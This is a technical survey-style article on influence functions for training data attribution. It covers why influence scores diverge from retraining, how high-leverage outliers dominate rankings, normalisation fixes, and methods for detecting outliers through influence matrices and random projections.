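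On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. When Basu and colleagues trained the model for two more epochs (passes through the data) without removing any images, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.68. A change that large can hide the effect of removing one image, so retraining may not have measured that effect reliably.

Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, found the same problem in much smaller models. They trained small image networks to tell 0 from 1 on 1,000 digits, and A from B on about 800 handwritten letters, changing only the random starting weights between runs. For a given test image, the influence scores from two runs had an average correlation of 0.02 on the digits and 0.00 on the letters. The actual effects of retraining without each point were about as unstable, with correlations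 of 0.04 and 0.01. Changing the order of the training data or the batch size caused similar instability.

Even so, the two networks agreed on about 26% of the top tenth of training points on the digits, compared with 10% expected by chance. This could happen if a few points score highly regardless of the starting weights, but Karthikeyan and Søgaard did not check which points the networks agreed on. Averaging over 20 networks did not make the influence scores more stable. For retraining, it raised the correlation to 0.60 on the digits but left it near zero on the letters.

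### The proximal Bregman response function

A poor match with retraining can mean that the score is a bad estimate, or that it estimates something else. Bae, Ng and colleagues, in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), argue for the second. They split the mismatch into five parts:

- Retraining from scratch can end in a different minimum from retraining that starts at the trained weights.
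- Damping keeps the estimated parameters close to the trained ones.
- Training usually stops early, so retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.
- The influence function replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- For large models, the product with the inverse Hessian is itself approximate.

In their experiments on neural networks, the first three accounted for most of the mismatch. They regard these as differences between questions and only the last two as errors. They therefore define a quantity that builds in the first three, the proximal Bregman response function. Let θ_s be the weights at which training stopped. The function gives the parameters θ that minimise

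(1/n) [D_1(θ) + … + D_n(θ)] - (1/n) L(z_i, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ - θ_s‖².

D_j(θ) is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the prediction for training point j has moved from the one at θ_s. For the loss ½(y - prediction)², it is half the squared change in the prediction. The first term holds the network's predictions where they are, including its mistakes. The second favors a higher loss on point i, and the third keeps the weights near θ_s. Without the second term, θ_s would be the minimum no matter how early training had stopped. The question is now how this network would change if it unlearned point i while disturbing its other predictions as little as possible, rather than what a network trained without point i would look like.

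Bae and colleagues deleted random training points from a subset of the handwritten digits and correlated the influence estimates with three versions of the truth:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from trained weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | -0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | -0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | -0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | -0.28 | 0.98 |
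| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

These are ordinary correlations from only 20 deletions per network, so the individual figures are rough, but the last column still differs very clearly from the other two. Rank correlations with the new quantity were lower for some networks, such as 0.52 for LeNet.

This reply does not make the estimate accurate for high-leverage points. In least squares without damping, the proximal Bregman response is the same as exact deletion, because the quadratic parts of D_i and of the subtracted loss cancel, leaving only the curvature of the other points. For the outlier (10,0), it gives a slope change of 1.083, while the influence function gives 0.069. The missing factor comes from the straight-line error, the fourth part of the mismatch. Bae and colleagues found that error to be small, but they deleted points at random, and a random sample of 20 will rarely contain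 an extreme outlier.

Whether the new quantity is the right target depends on the purpose. Bae and colleagues point out that finding mislabelled examples does not require knowing the exact result of retraining, and they show that the new quantity can find them. Someone who plans to delete a suspicious record and retrain does need to know that result, and for a deep network the score predicts it poorly.

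A high influence score is weaker evidence of an outlier in a deep network than in least-squares regression, where the effect of deleting a point depends only on the data. In a deep network, the score is computed for one set of trained weights and one choice of damping, and another run on the same data may give the same point an ordinary score. Before claiming that the point is an outlier in the dataset, one would want to see it stand out over many runs.

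### Tests against retraining since 2025

Averaging over more runs can reveal an effect that is hard to detect in a single run. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) examines a small network trained on measurements of concrete. With one retraining per deleted point, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero, because random variation between runs was much larger than the effect of any one point. A correlation appeared when the comparison used averages over many random seeds. The predictions came from differentiating through the training steps rather than from the Hessian formula, so the result may not hold for influence functions. It does show that leaving out one point can have a consistent average effect, though 20 runs may be too few to detect it.

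*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) also recommends averaging scores over several trained models to deal with the dependence on the starting point. Averaging does not restore the leverage factor, which is missing from each score.

For language models, researchers have mostly removed whole groups of examples. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. They then removed every sentence containing a certain grammatical construction, or expressing a certain fact, and trained a second model on the rest. By comparing the two models, they identified the test sentences that the first model got right because of the removed data, and then checked whether influence functions picked out that data. On average the high-scoring examples were relevant, but they did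 not always contain the construction or fact. Sindlinger and colleagues also describe a study by Dai and colleagues (2026), in which removing the most influential training sentences lowered accuracy on grammar tests more than removing the same number at random.

Both studies suggest that the scores are informative about groups of sentences. Neither provides much evidence about single outliers, especially since Sindlinger and colleagues scaled every gradient to the same length to keep outliers with very long gradients from dominating the scores.

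## Why does one outlier affect so many test predictions?

Each of a training point's influence scores is the inner product of the same parameter shift, s_i = (1/n) H^-1 g_i, with a test gradient. An inner product equals the two lengths times the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

I(i, test) = ‖s_i‖ × ‖g_test‖ × cos(s_i, g_test)

The length of the test gradient multiplies every training point's score on that test point by the same factor, so it doesn't affect their order. The order depends on the length of the parameter shift each training point causes and the cosine of the angle between that shift and the test gradient. The cosine lies between -1 and 1, but the length has no upper limit. Suppose an ordinary training point shifts the parameters by 1 unit and an outlier shifts them by 10. Even if the ordinary shift lines up perfectly with the test gradient, the outlier has the larger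 absolute score whenever its cosine is above 0.1 or below -0.1, which corresponds to an angle under about 84 degrees or over about 96 degrees.

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, use this geometry to separate global from local influence. A training point with a long shift is likely to have large scores on many different test points, so its influence is global. A point with a short shift has large scores only on test points whose gradients lie along that shift, so its influence is local. Dawid and colleagues saw this difference in their network for recognising phases of matter. For a test state deep inside one phase, the most helpful training states lay closer to the boundary between the phases, where states are least representative, than the most similar training states did. After they divided each score by the length of the training state's shift, the five most helpful states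 were much closer to the test state.

The decomposition does not depend on the Hessian formula. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) studies influence scores from differentiating through an entire training run. The matrix of these scores is also a product of test gradients and parameter shifts, with one shift per training point.

An outlier can have the largest influence on many test predictions even in a large model, because high dimensionality weakens the influence of ordinary training points too. Two unrelated directions among many parameters are almost perpendicular. With 10,000 parameters, their cosine is typically about 0.01. Suppose there are 10,000 ordinary points with shifts of length 1, the outlier's shift has length 10, and all directions are random. The best-aligned ordinary shift then has a cosine of about 0.04 with a given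 test gradient. The outlier needs a cosine of only 0.004 to have more influence, which happens for about 69% of test points. But if a training point is similar to the test point and its shift has a cosine of 0.5, the outlier needs 0.05, which is five times its typical value, so it will almost never have the largest influence.

### Helped, harmed and unaffected test points

In a trained classifier, test gradients have parts in common, so their directions are not random. *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) shows this for a linear classifier, where the cosine between two gradients is the cosine between the two inputs times the cosine between two residual vectors. A residual vector lists the predicted probability of each class, with 1 subtracted from the probability of the labeled class.

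Take an outlier with the label "cat", to which the model gives probabilities of 0.1 for cat, 0.8 for dog and 0.1 for truck. Its residual vector is (-0.9, 0.8, 0.1). Here is how it compares with four test images:

| Label of test image | P(cat) | P(dog) | P(truck) | Cosine between residual vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| Dog | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | -0.81 |
| Truck | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | -0.10 |
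| Truck | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.41 |

The outlier raises the probability of "cat" and lowers that of "dog". This helps the cat image, harms the dog image, and barely affects the first truck. It also helps the second truck, which the model slightly confuses with a dog, so an outlier can help a test image from an unrelated class. Two images with the same label never have a negative residual cosine, so one badly fitted cat can help nearly every cat in a test set. These figures leave out the inverse Hessian, which can change the cosines and even their signs.

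In regression, a graph can show which test points the outlier doesn't affect. In the earlier five-point example, the fitted lines with and without the outlier (10,0) cross at x = 1.35. Removing the outlier does not change the prediction there, so a test point with that input has a score of zero whatever its label. Its gradient is orthogonal to the shift. Far from the crossing, whether the outlier helps depends on the test point's label. At x = 8, removing the outlier raises the prediction from 0.8 to 8, which reduces the error for a test point at (8,8) but increases it for one at (8,0).

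An outlier's scores on all the training points, including itself, add up to zero because the training gradients do. Its score on itself is positive, so its scores on the other points must add up to the negative of that amount. In the first example, with the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40, the point 40 has a self-influence of 180 and scores of -54, -48, -42 and -36 on the other four. A test point that resembles the bulk of the data will usually have a negative score too, but one with the value 30 would have a score of +120.

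By the same argument, the scores of all the training points on a single test point add up to zero. Chen and colleagues found that this was nearly true of their influence matrix. If an outlier has a large negative score on a test point, the other training points' scores must add up to a positive number that balances it. A list of the most helpful training points for that test point will leave out the outlier, even if its absolute score is the largest. Counting how often an outlier appears in such lists therefore understates how many test predictions it affects.

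Dawid and colleagues note that anomalies in the training data may not affect what a network learns, especially under strong regularisation, and that their influence is then zero on every test point.

### Self-influence as a measure of average reach

Barshan and colleagues prove an identity that makes "global effect" precise. It applies when the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. Pick one of the training inputs at random, draw a label for it from the model's own predicted probabilities, and let g be the gradient of that artificial point. The Fisher information matrix, F, is the average of g g^T over all such draws. If F takes the place of the Hessian, the influence score of training point i on the artificial point is (1/n) g^T F^-1 g_i. Squaring this and averaging over the draws gives

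average of I² = (1/n²) g_i^T F^-1 (average of g g^T) F^-1 g_i = (1/n²) g_i^T F^-1 g_i.

The middle matrix is F, so it cancels one of the two inverses. The average squared influence is therefore g_i^T F^-1 g_i if the score omits the factor 1/n, or the point's self-influence divided by n if the score includes it. A training point with four times the self-influence of another typically has scores twice as large. Barshan and colleagues also show that limiting this average is equivalent to limiting the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities move.

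In logistic regression F equals H, because the second derivatives of the loss don't depend on the label. In other models the two are close if the predicted probabilities are close to the true ones. Barshan and colleagues found that using either one gives similar examples in practice.

Real labels can differ a lot from those the model would generate. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40, squared loss corresponds to a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 1. If test labels came from that distribution, the point 40 would have a typical score of 6 in absolute value. Its actual scores on the other four points are six to nine times as large, because those points lie six to nine standard deviations from the mean.

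An average also doesn't show how widely the influence is spread. A mean square of 1 could come from scores of 1 on every test point, or from scores of 10 on one test point in a hundred and zero on the rest. The four children in Koh and Liang's hospital data had very large scores on a child in the test set, but they may have had little effect on predictions for the adults. High self-influence therefore suggests that a point may have global influence, but doesn't prove it.

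Self-influence also lacks the leverage factor 1/(1 - h_i). In least squares it equals h_i e_i², the leverage times the squared residual. In the five-point example, this is 0.78 for (0,0), 0.64 for (3,3) and 0.38 for the outlier. Dividing by (1 - h_i)² gives the sum of the squared changes in the five fitted values when the point is actually removed. For the same three points, these sums are 1.9, 1.0 and 93.6. They are proportional to Cook's distances, so Cook's distance measures average reach exactly, while self-influence only estimates it.

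### How many training images come first?

Barshan and colleagues measured how much test points overlap in their top-ranked training points. They trained a logistic regression on the handwritten digits of MNIST (92% test accuracy) and a small convolutional network on the photographs of CIFAR-10 (73%). They found the training images with the highest positive scores for each of 10,000 test images, then counted the distinct training images across all the test images. They repeated this after dividing each score by the length of the training image's parameter shift, and again after dividing it by the square root of the image's self-influence.

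| Data | Score | Distinct images in first place | Distinct images in the top five | Mean probability of own label, first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Influence | 2,704 | 4,984 | 0.17 |
| MNIST | Divided by shift length | 8,582 | 29,317 | 0.93 |
| MNIST | Divided by root of self-influence | 8,776 | 30,431 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Influence | 2,279 | 4,869 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | Divided by shift length | 8,264 | 26,381 | 0.92 |
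| CIFAR-10 | Divided by root of self-influence | 8,336 | 26,550 | 0.93 |

Some test images would share a top-ranked training image by chance. If the top-ranked image for each of MNIST's 10,000 test images were drawn at random from the 60,000 training images, about 9,200 distinct images would rank first. The normalised scores give close to that number, and the ordinary scores give far fewer. Under the ordinary scores, 4,984 training images fill the 50,000 top-five places, so each appears about ten times on average.

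The last column gives the average probability that the model assigns to these images' own labels. For the MNIST images that rank first under ordinary influence, it is 0.17, so the model misclassifies most of them. There are 2,704 such images, about 4.5% of the training set, so a minority of badly fitted images takes most of the top places. A single image may also rank first for a large part of the test set, but the counts don't show how unevenly the top places are distributed.

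Barshan and colleagues give a two-dimensional example with a straight decision boundary. One outlier is the most influential training point for every test input in a large region, and everywhere else the most influential point is one of five other high-loss points. When they normalise the scores, the outlier's region shrinks, and the most influential point outside it is one of 65 others.

The training images that ordinary influence ranks highest also bear little resemblance to the test images. Barshan and colleagues compared the top-ranked images with each test image's nearest neighbours in pixel distance. On MNIST, the overlap was at most 2.7% for ordinary influence and 26% to 35% for the normalised scores. On CIFAR-10, it was about 1% for ordinary influence and 3% to 6% for the normalised scores. Pixel distance is a crude measure of similarity, so a low overlap alone wouldn't show that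 a score is poor, but the difference between the scores on MNIST is large.

An easier example to read comes from a third model, which classifies surnames by language. For the Russian name Vasyukov, the six most influential training names, including Tokovoi, Bakai and Jugai, were all Russian names that the model had misclassified as Japanese. After normalisation, the top six all ended in "kov". The misclassified names probably raise the probability of "Russian" for many inputs, as the badly fitted cat raised the probability of "cat".

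### Retraining without the top-ranked image

The counts above are based on estimated scores. To check the effects directly, Barshan and colleagues picked 100 MNIST test images at random. For each one, they removed the top-ranked training image, retrained the logistic regression with the same random seed, and measured the changes. The last column of the table is the square root of the summed squares of the loss changes over the training set.

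| Image removed | Change in test loss | Length of parameter shift | Change in training losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest influence | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| Highest after dividing by shift length | 0.0084 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| Highest after dividing by root of self-influence | 0.0086 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

Removing the image with the highest influence moved the parameters about ten times as far as removing the image chosen by normalised influence. But it changed the loss on the chosen test image only slightly more, and the difference is smaller than the standard errors of about 0.0025. Most of the larger shift must therefore have been perpendicular to the test gradient, so it could affect other images but not this one.

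The last column suggests that the removed image affected other images. But if the sum includes the removed image, that image's own loss may account for much of the total, because a model usually fits an unusual image much worse after training without it. The parameter shift doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence of a global effect.

It is less certain how much better aligned the normalised choices are. Dividing the average loss change by the average shift gives 0.27 when choosing by highest influence and 2.1 when choosing by score divided by shift length, nearly an eightfold difference. But when Barshan and colleagues calculated the ratio for each test image and averaged the results, they got 0.31 and 0.46, with standard errors of about half those values. A few test images with large changes probably dominate the averages in the table.

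### The same images for every class

Hanawa and colleagues explain the overlap with an inequality. Let φ = H^-1/2 g, so that a score is proportional to the inner product of two such vectors, and the squared length of φ_i is n times the self-influence of point i. An unsuitable training point j then outranks a suitable point i, no matter how well i is aligned, if

‖φ_i‖ < ‖φ_j‖ cos(φ_test, φ_j).

A training point with an extremely large norm can rank first for a test point even if the cosine between them is only just above zero. Hanawa and colleagues found that this happened on CIFAR-10. Only the few training images with very large norms ranked first, and the same images did so for test images of many different classes.

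Another test measured how often the top-ranked training point had the class that the model predicted for the test point. It covered six image, text and tabular datasets, with 500 test points in each of ten runs. On average, the classes matched for 37% of test points when ranking by ordinary influence and 78% when ranking by influence divided by the square root of self-influence. The match rate was 99.6% when ranking by the cosine between the training and test gradients, without the Hessian.

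Hanawa and colleagues' test checks whether an explanation looks plausible, so an accurate score can fail it. For example, in the table of residual vectors, the badly fitted cat does improve the prediction for a truck that the model slightly confuses with a dog. They also trained their CIFAR-10 models on only a tenth of the images, which leaves each test image with fewer similar training images and makes it easier for outliers to rank first.

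*Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) reports a similar pattern for deliberately mislabeled digits. It compares the most helpful training images for a test image of a 5 with and without scaling all gradients to the same length. Without the scaling, a different digit mislabeled as a 5 could be among the most helpful images. With it, the top three were real 5s in a similar style.

### Two sentences that lead for nearly every test sentence

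Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of individual training sentences by continuing to train a finished model, in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*. They used BERT, a pretrained language model, adapted to classify phrases from film reviews as positive or negative (the SST-2 dataset). They trained it for up to one more epoch while cancelling the loss of one training sentence. They did this for 50 training sentences, averaged over 100 random orders of the data, and compared the effects on 100 test sentences.

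In almost all cases, the same two training sentences had the most influence. They were "outnumber the hits by three-to-one", labeled negative, and "a fresh infusion", labeled positive. Nearly all the other effects were close to zero. Wei and colleagues measured these effects by training, so an error in the influence formula can't explain the pattern.

Both sentences are labeled correctly. Wei and colleagues point out that the first is hard to classify because "hits" is normally positive and the model has to combine it with "outnumber". The second is not obviously unusual. A training point can therefore have global influence without being an outlier in its inputs or its label.

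The 50 sentences were a random sample from a training set of about 67,000. If two in 50 have effects this large, the full set could contain thousands more, and these two might rarely rank first among them. The experiment also measures how sensitive a finished model is to a sentence, which can differ from what the sentence contributed during the original training.

Wei and colleagues found, however, that the effects varied more smoothly on American census records, where a small network predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. In the two cases they describe, the most influential records differed from one case to the other and were broadly similar to the test person. For a high-income 61-year-old white man working in shipping, the most helpful record was that of a high-income white construction labourer, and the most harmful was that of a low-income white metalworker.

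### Generative models

In image generators, a training image can have a long gradient without being unusual. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and each training step uses a randomly chosen noise level, or timestep. Xie, Li and colleagues (2024) studied these models in *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* using TracIn, which adds up inner products between training and test gradients at several stages of training. TracIn does not use the inverse Hessian, but long gradients still produce large scores.

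Researchers took the ten most influential training images for each of 16 test images and counted how many of these 160 were distinct. A share of 100% would mean no overlap.

| Training images | TracIn | With gradients scaled to equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Faces (CelebA) | 31% | 96% |
| Paintings (ArtBench-2) | 29% | 81% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 59% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73% | 86% |

For the faces, about 50 images filled all 160 places. *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2023) also reports many "generally influential" images in CelebA, using an approximation based on an ensemble of models.

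Xie and colleagues traced much of the overlap to the timestep. In the paintings dataset, gradients tended to be longer at noisier timesteps, and the image with the longest gradient did not look exceptional. When they took 500 images with scores near zero and recomputed each score at the timestep where that image had its longest gradient, the images rose by an average of 4,287 places in a ranking of 10,000. Images therefore often ranked near the top because of a randomly drawn timestep rather than because they were outliers.

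Real outliers made the problem worse. When Xie and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 photographs of aeroplanes and 200 handwritten zeros, TracIn often ranked the zeros as the most influential training examples for aeroplanes. Its top lists for aeroplanes contained a smaller share of aeroplanes than a random selection would have. The highest-ranked zeros had also been trained at or near the timesteps with the longest gradients, so both their being outliers and their timesteps contributed to their rank.

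Recent studies of language models usually remove the effect of gradient length before ranking training examples. Sindlinger and colleagues adopted their scaling from *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024). *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) divides scores by a measure of the training gradient's length to keep sentences with large gradients from dominating. This precaution suggests researchers expect the problem in large models too, but rankings made this way can't show for how many test sentences a single outlier would otherwise rank first.

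Some general influence can remain even when gradients have equal lengths, because test gradients can still share a direction. Sindlinger and colleagues describe work by Kowal and colleagues (2026) in which ranking by test loss brought up training examples tied to generic concepts in a prompt rather than the trait under study. Sindlinger and colleagues' own experiments include a comparison that can reduce this effect. They score each training sentence on a correct test sentence and on an incorrect version that differs only in the property of interest, then subtract the second score from the first. A training sentence that affects both versions equally gets a difference of zero, however large its two scores are.

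## How can test gradients be used to find outliers?

An outlier that shifts the parameters a long way usually has large scores on many test points, so its column in the influence matrix is long. To search for outliers this way, an analyst takes these steps:

1. Choose m test points and compute the gradient of each, g_test, at the trained parameters.
2. Solve a linear system for each training point, which gives its parameter shift (1/n) H^-1 g_i, or for each test point, which gives H^-1 g_test.
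3. Take dot products to fill the influence matrix, with one row per test point and one column per training point.
4. Summarise each column as a single number, such as its length.
5. Flag the training points whose number lies far above the median.

With 60,000 training points and 500 test points, step 2 takes 60,000 solves for the parameter shifts but only 500 for the test points. The shifts may still be worth computing, because they don't depend on the test set, so the analyst can reuse them.

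The squared length of a column is the sum of its squared entries. For a training point with parameter shift s_i, this is

s_i^T M s_i, where M is the sum of g_test g_test^T over the test points.

A column therefore measures a shift only along directions that the test gradients cover. If the shift is perpendicular to every test gradient, the column is zero no matter how large the shift is.

### An influence matrix for five points

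The dataset with four points on the line y = x and an outlier at (10,0) is small enough that we can compute the matrix exactly. Each entry below is the true change in the prediction at a test input when we delete one training point. We use predictions so that the test points don't need labels.

| Test input | (0,0) | (1,1) | (2,2) | (3,3) | (10,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.84 | +0.16 | -0.24 | -0.47 | -1.46 |
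| 3 | +0.48 | +0.11 | -0.18 | -0.45 | +1.78 |
| 5 | +0.25 | +0.07 | -0.15 | -0.43 | +3.95 |
| Column length | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 4.57 |
| Signed sum | +1.57 | +0.35 | -0.57 | -1.35 | +4.27 |
| Times in first place | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The outlier has the largest effect in every row, and its column is more than four times as long as any other.

The search fails if the matrix is filled with influence function estimates instead. These omit the leverage factor, so each column is multiplied by 1 - h_i. The length of the outlier's column falls from 4.57 to 0.29, the median of the five, and (0,0) has the longest column, at 0.63. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) avoids this error in linear models by using an exact formula. An analyst who uses this procedure on a model with high-leverage points should at least divide each column by 1 - h_i.

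The result also depends on the test inputs. At x = 1.35, removing the outlier doesn't change the prediction. Between about 0.65 and 1.92, removing (0,0) changes the prediction more than removing the outlier does. If all the test inputs lay in that range, the search would pick out (0,0), an ordinary point.

Deep networks show a similar dependence. Basu and colleagues listed the five most influential training images for each of two CIFAR-10 test images. All five showed aeroplanes when the test image was an aeroplane, but two of the five came from other classes when it was a bird. An analyst who looked only at the aeroplane results would have had no reason to suspect those two images.

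### Column lengths, top-k counts and signed sums

The length of a test gradient multiplies every entry in its row, so a few test points with long gradients can dominate the column lengths. Scaling the test gradients to equal length prevents this without changing the lengths of the parameter shifts, so outliers still stand out.

Another option is to count the test points for which each training point has one of the k largest absolute scores. The lengths of the test gradients don't affect this count, but it ignores how much larger a training point's score is than the others. Some training points also have to fill the top k places even if the dataset has no outliers. With 500 test points and k = 5, there are 2,500 places for 60,000 training points, so most training points have a count of zero. The median count is then zero, which makes a cutoff based on it useless.

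The signed sum adds the entries in a column with their signs, so it can be close to zero for a training point with large effects. In the five-point example, removing the outlier raises the prediction at x = 8 from 0.8 to 8. With the loss ½(y - prediction)², this lowers the loss on the test point (8,8) by 25.9 and raises the loss on the test point (8,0.8) by 25.9. The outlier harms the first test point and helps the second, so its signed sum over the two is almost zero.

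A training point's influences on different predictions can also cancel when summed. If we change the test inputs in the table from 0, 3 and 5 to 0, 1 and 3, the outlier's signed sum becomes -0.06, the smallest of the five in absolute value, but its column is still the longest, at 2.34.

The signed sum over test losses is still useful for estimating whether removing a point would improve performance on the whole test set. A wrong label should usually make that performance worse. *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (2025) uses this reasoning to look for mislabelled examples by their effect on validation loss. But the signed sum may miss a point that causes large errors for one group of test points and large improvements for another, and such a point also needs attention.

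Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, tested several ways to summarize a training point's influence scores on three image datasets and three tabular ones. They inserted wrong labels or anomalous examples into the training data, usually 10% of it, and scored the training points with TracIn on validation data that they assumed to be clean. The signed sum performed worst, which they attribute to positive and negative scores cancelling. The mean absolute score avoids this, but both did worse on randomly flipped labels than self-influence, which needs no test points.

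None of the summaries could pick out anomalous images. These included pictures from a different dataset, such as clothing among handwritten digits, that had been given one of the existing labels. In the case that Myrtakis and colleagues checked, the network predicted the assigned label for all of these pictures, so their gradients were probably short by the end of training. If so, their influence scores were all small, and a better summary of those scores wouldn't find them.

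### Where to put the cutoff

The median is a better baseline than the mean because one extreme column hardly changes it. A common rule measures spread by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their median. Multiplying this deviation by 1.48 makes it match the standard deviation for normally distributed data. The rule flags any value more than three of these scaled deviations above the median.

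In the table above, the median column length is 0.78 and the scaled deviation is 0.66, so the cutoff is 2.76. Only the outlier exceeds it. A cutoff of three standard deviations above the mean would be 6.82, which the outlier does not exceed because it inflates both the mean and the standard deviation.

Three units is still an arbitrary cutoff. Even if the column lengths of 60,000 ordinary training points were normally distributed, about 80 would exceed it by chance. Real column lengths are often skewed to the right, which would push more ordinary points past the cutoff. *Testing Most Influential Sets* takes a more principled approach for linear models by working out how large the maximum influence should be in ordinary data. An analyst can then test whether the observed maximum is excessive.

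There is little evidence on how well a median cutoff works in practice. Myrtakis and colleagues set their cutoff from the share of bad examples, which they knew because they had inserted the examples themselves. Someone checking a real dataset doesn't know this share.

### Quantum states with a flipped sign

Dawid and colleagues found outliers from a single row of the influence matrix. Their network classified the states of a 12-site chain, on which particles hop between neighbouring sites and interact with adjacent particles. The particles spread evenly along the chain when the interaction is weak (a phase called a Luttinger liquid), but occupied and empty sites alternate when it is strong (a charge-density wave). The input was the chain's lowest-energy state, written as a vector of 924 numbers, and the label was the phase. The network had only 720 parameters, so they could compute the Hessian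 explicitly.

Multiplying such a vector by -1 changes nothing measurable, so the sign should be irrelevant to the phase. To test whether the network ignored the sign, Dawid and colleagues trained it on a set in which the large majority of states had a positive sign and several had a negative one. The trained network accurately classified positive-sign test states and negative-sign charge-density waves, but it was less accurate on negative-sign Luttinger liquids.

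They then chose one positive-sign test state near the transition between the phases and plotted every training state's influence on it against the interaction strength. The positive-sign training states formed two smooth curves, one for each phase. The negative-sign training states appeared as several isolated points off the curves.

This differs from looking for long columns. The flipped states stood out because their scores differed from those of states with nearly the same interaction strength, even if other states had larger scores. The method works because the states can be ordered by interaction strength. A collection of photographs has no such natural order, so an analyst would need some other way to decide what score each photograph ought to have. Dawid and colleagues present this as a demonstration on one test state, without a detection rate or a comparison with simpler checks. Here,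 an analyst could have found the same states by glancing at the signs of the vectors.

In a further experiment, half the training states had a positive sign and half had a negative sign. The network was now accurate on test states of both signs, but it had not learned to ignore the sign. When Dawid and colleagues computed the scores for one negative-sign test state, the negative-sign training states followed the smooth curves, while the positive-sign ones separated from them, most strongly near the transition. The most influential training states always had the same sign as the test state. Every network they trained in their experiments distinguished the signs in this way, despite its high accuracy.

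The sign marked a few outliers in the unbalanced set and half the data in the balanced one. The influence scores detected the sign in both sets, but a rule that flags rare, extreme points would have suited only the unbalanced set.

Anomalies that a network ignores score zero on every test point, so a search for long columns would miss them. Plotting the scores against the interaction strength might reveal them, since a score of zero would stand out among neighbours with large scores. Dawid and colleagues suggest that knowing which outliers a model ignores could help improve the model or its training.

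### Storing gradients for large models

The matrix is much harder to fill for a large language model. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) note in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* that one training gradient of a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB. For a model with 32 billion parameters it takes up 62.4 GB, so the gradients of a million training examples would need about 62 petabytes. An analyst who can't store the gradients has to recompute all of them for each new set of test points.

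Many methods therefore multiply each gradient by a random matrix P with far fewer rows than the model has parameters, and keep only the shorter vector. Let F be a curvature matrix that stands in for the Hessian, such as the average of g_i g_i^T over the training points. Apart from the factor 1/n, the score becomes

(P g_test)^T (P F P^T + λI)^-1 (P g_i).

The usual justification is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that a random projection roughly preserves the distances between a given set of vectors. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) object in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that the lemma does not cover the matrix inverse in the score. They prove that, without damping, the projection preserves all scores between gradients in the span of the training gradients only if it maps no nonzero vector in that span to zero. The projection therefore needs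 at least as many rows as the span has dimensions, which is typically about one row per training point when the model has more parameters than training points.

Damping reduces the number of rows needed to roughly the effective dimension,

μ_1/(μ_1 + λ) + μ_2/(μ_2 + λ) + …,

where the μ's are the eigenvalues of F. A direction with curvature far above λ adds almost 1 to this sum, and one with curvature far below λ adds almost nothing. With the damped score, Hu and colleagues can bound the error by a small fraction of

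√(g_i^T F^-1 g_i) × √(g_test^T F^-1 g_test).

The factor for the training point is proportional to the square root of its self-influence, so the bound is loosest for outliers. Even if an outlier has no true effect on a test point, its projected score could be larger than the correct scores of ordinary training points.

### Test gradients outside the span

A test gradient may also have a part that is perpendicular to every training gradient. When F is built from the training gradients, this part adds nothing to the true score, with or without damping, because multiplying a training gradient by F^-1 or (F + λI)^-1 leaves it in the span of the training gradients. But a random projection can mix the perpendicular part with the rest of the test gradient, and it then contributes to the score. Hu and colleagues call this leakage.

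Random projection can produce a nonzero influence score when the true score is zero, as in this example with two parameters. Suppose all the training gradients lie along the first axis, with F = diag(1, 0) and g_i = (1, 0), and the test gradient is (0, 1), so the true score is zero. Now let P be the single row (1, 1), which is a possible draw if each entry is 1 or -1 at random. Both gradients project to 1, and P F P^T is also 1, so the projected score without damping is 1, the same as the training point's projected score on itself.

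For k test gradients and a training set whose gradients span r dimensions, Hu and colleagues show that with high probability the leakage is at most

ε ‖g_i‖ ‖g_⊥‖ (1/λ + 2‖F‖/λ²),

where g_⊥ is the perpendicular part of the test gradient and ‖F‖ is the largest eigenvalue. The number of rows needed is of the order of (r + log k)/ε², so the leakage falls with the square root of the number of rows.

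Leakage matters for an outlier search because it is proportional to the length of the training gradient, not the length of the parameter shift. A training point with a long gradient along steep directions has a short shift, and its true column may be short. Leakage could make that column look long and lead the analyst to flag the wrong point. If the entries of P are normally distributed, the leakage for a given pair of points is equally likely to be positive or negative, so averaging each score over several projections reduces it. The analyst has to average the scores before calculating column lengths, because squaring the scores removes their signs.

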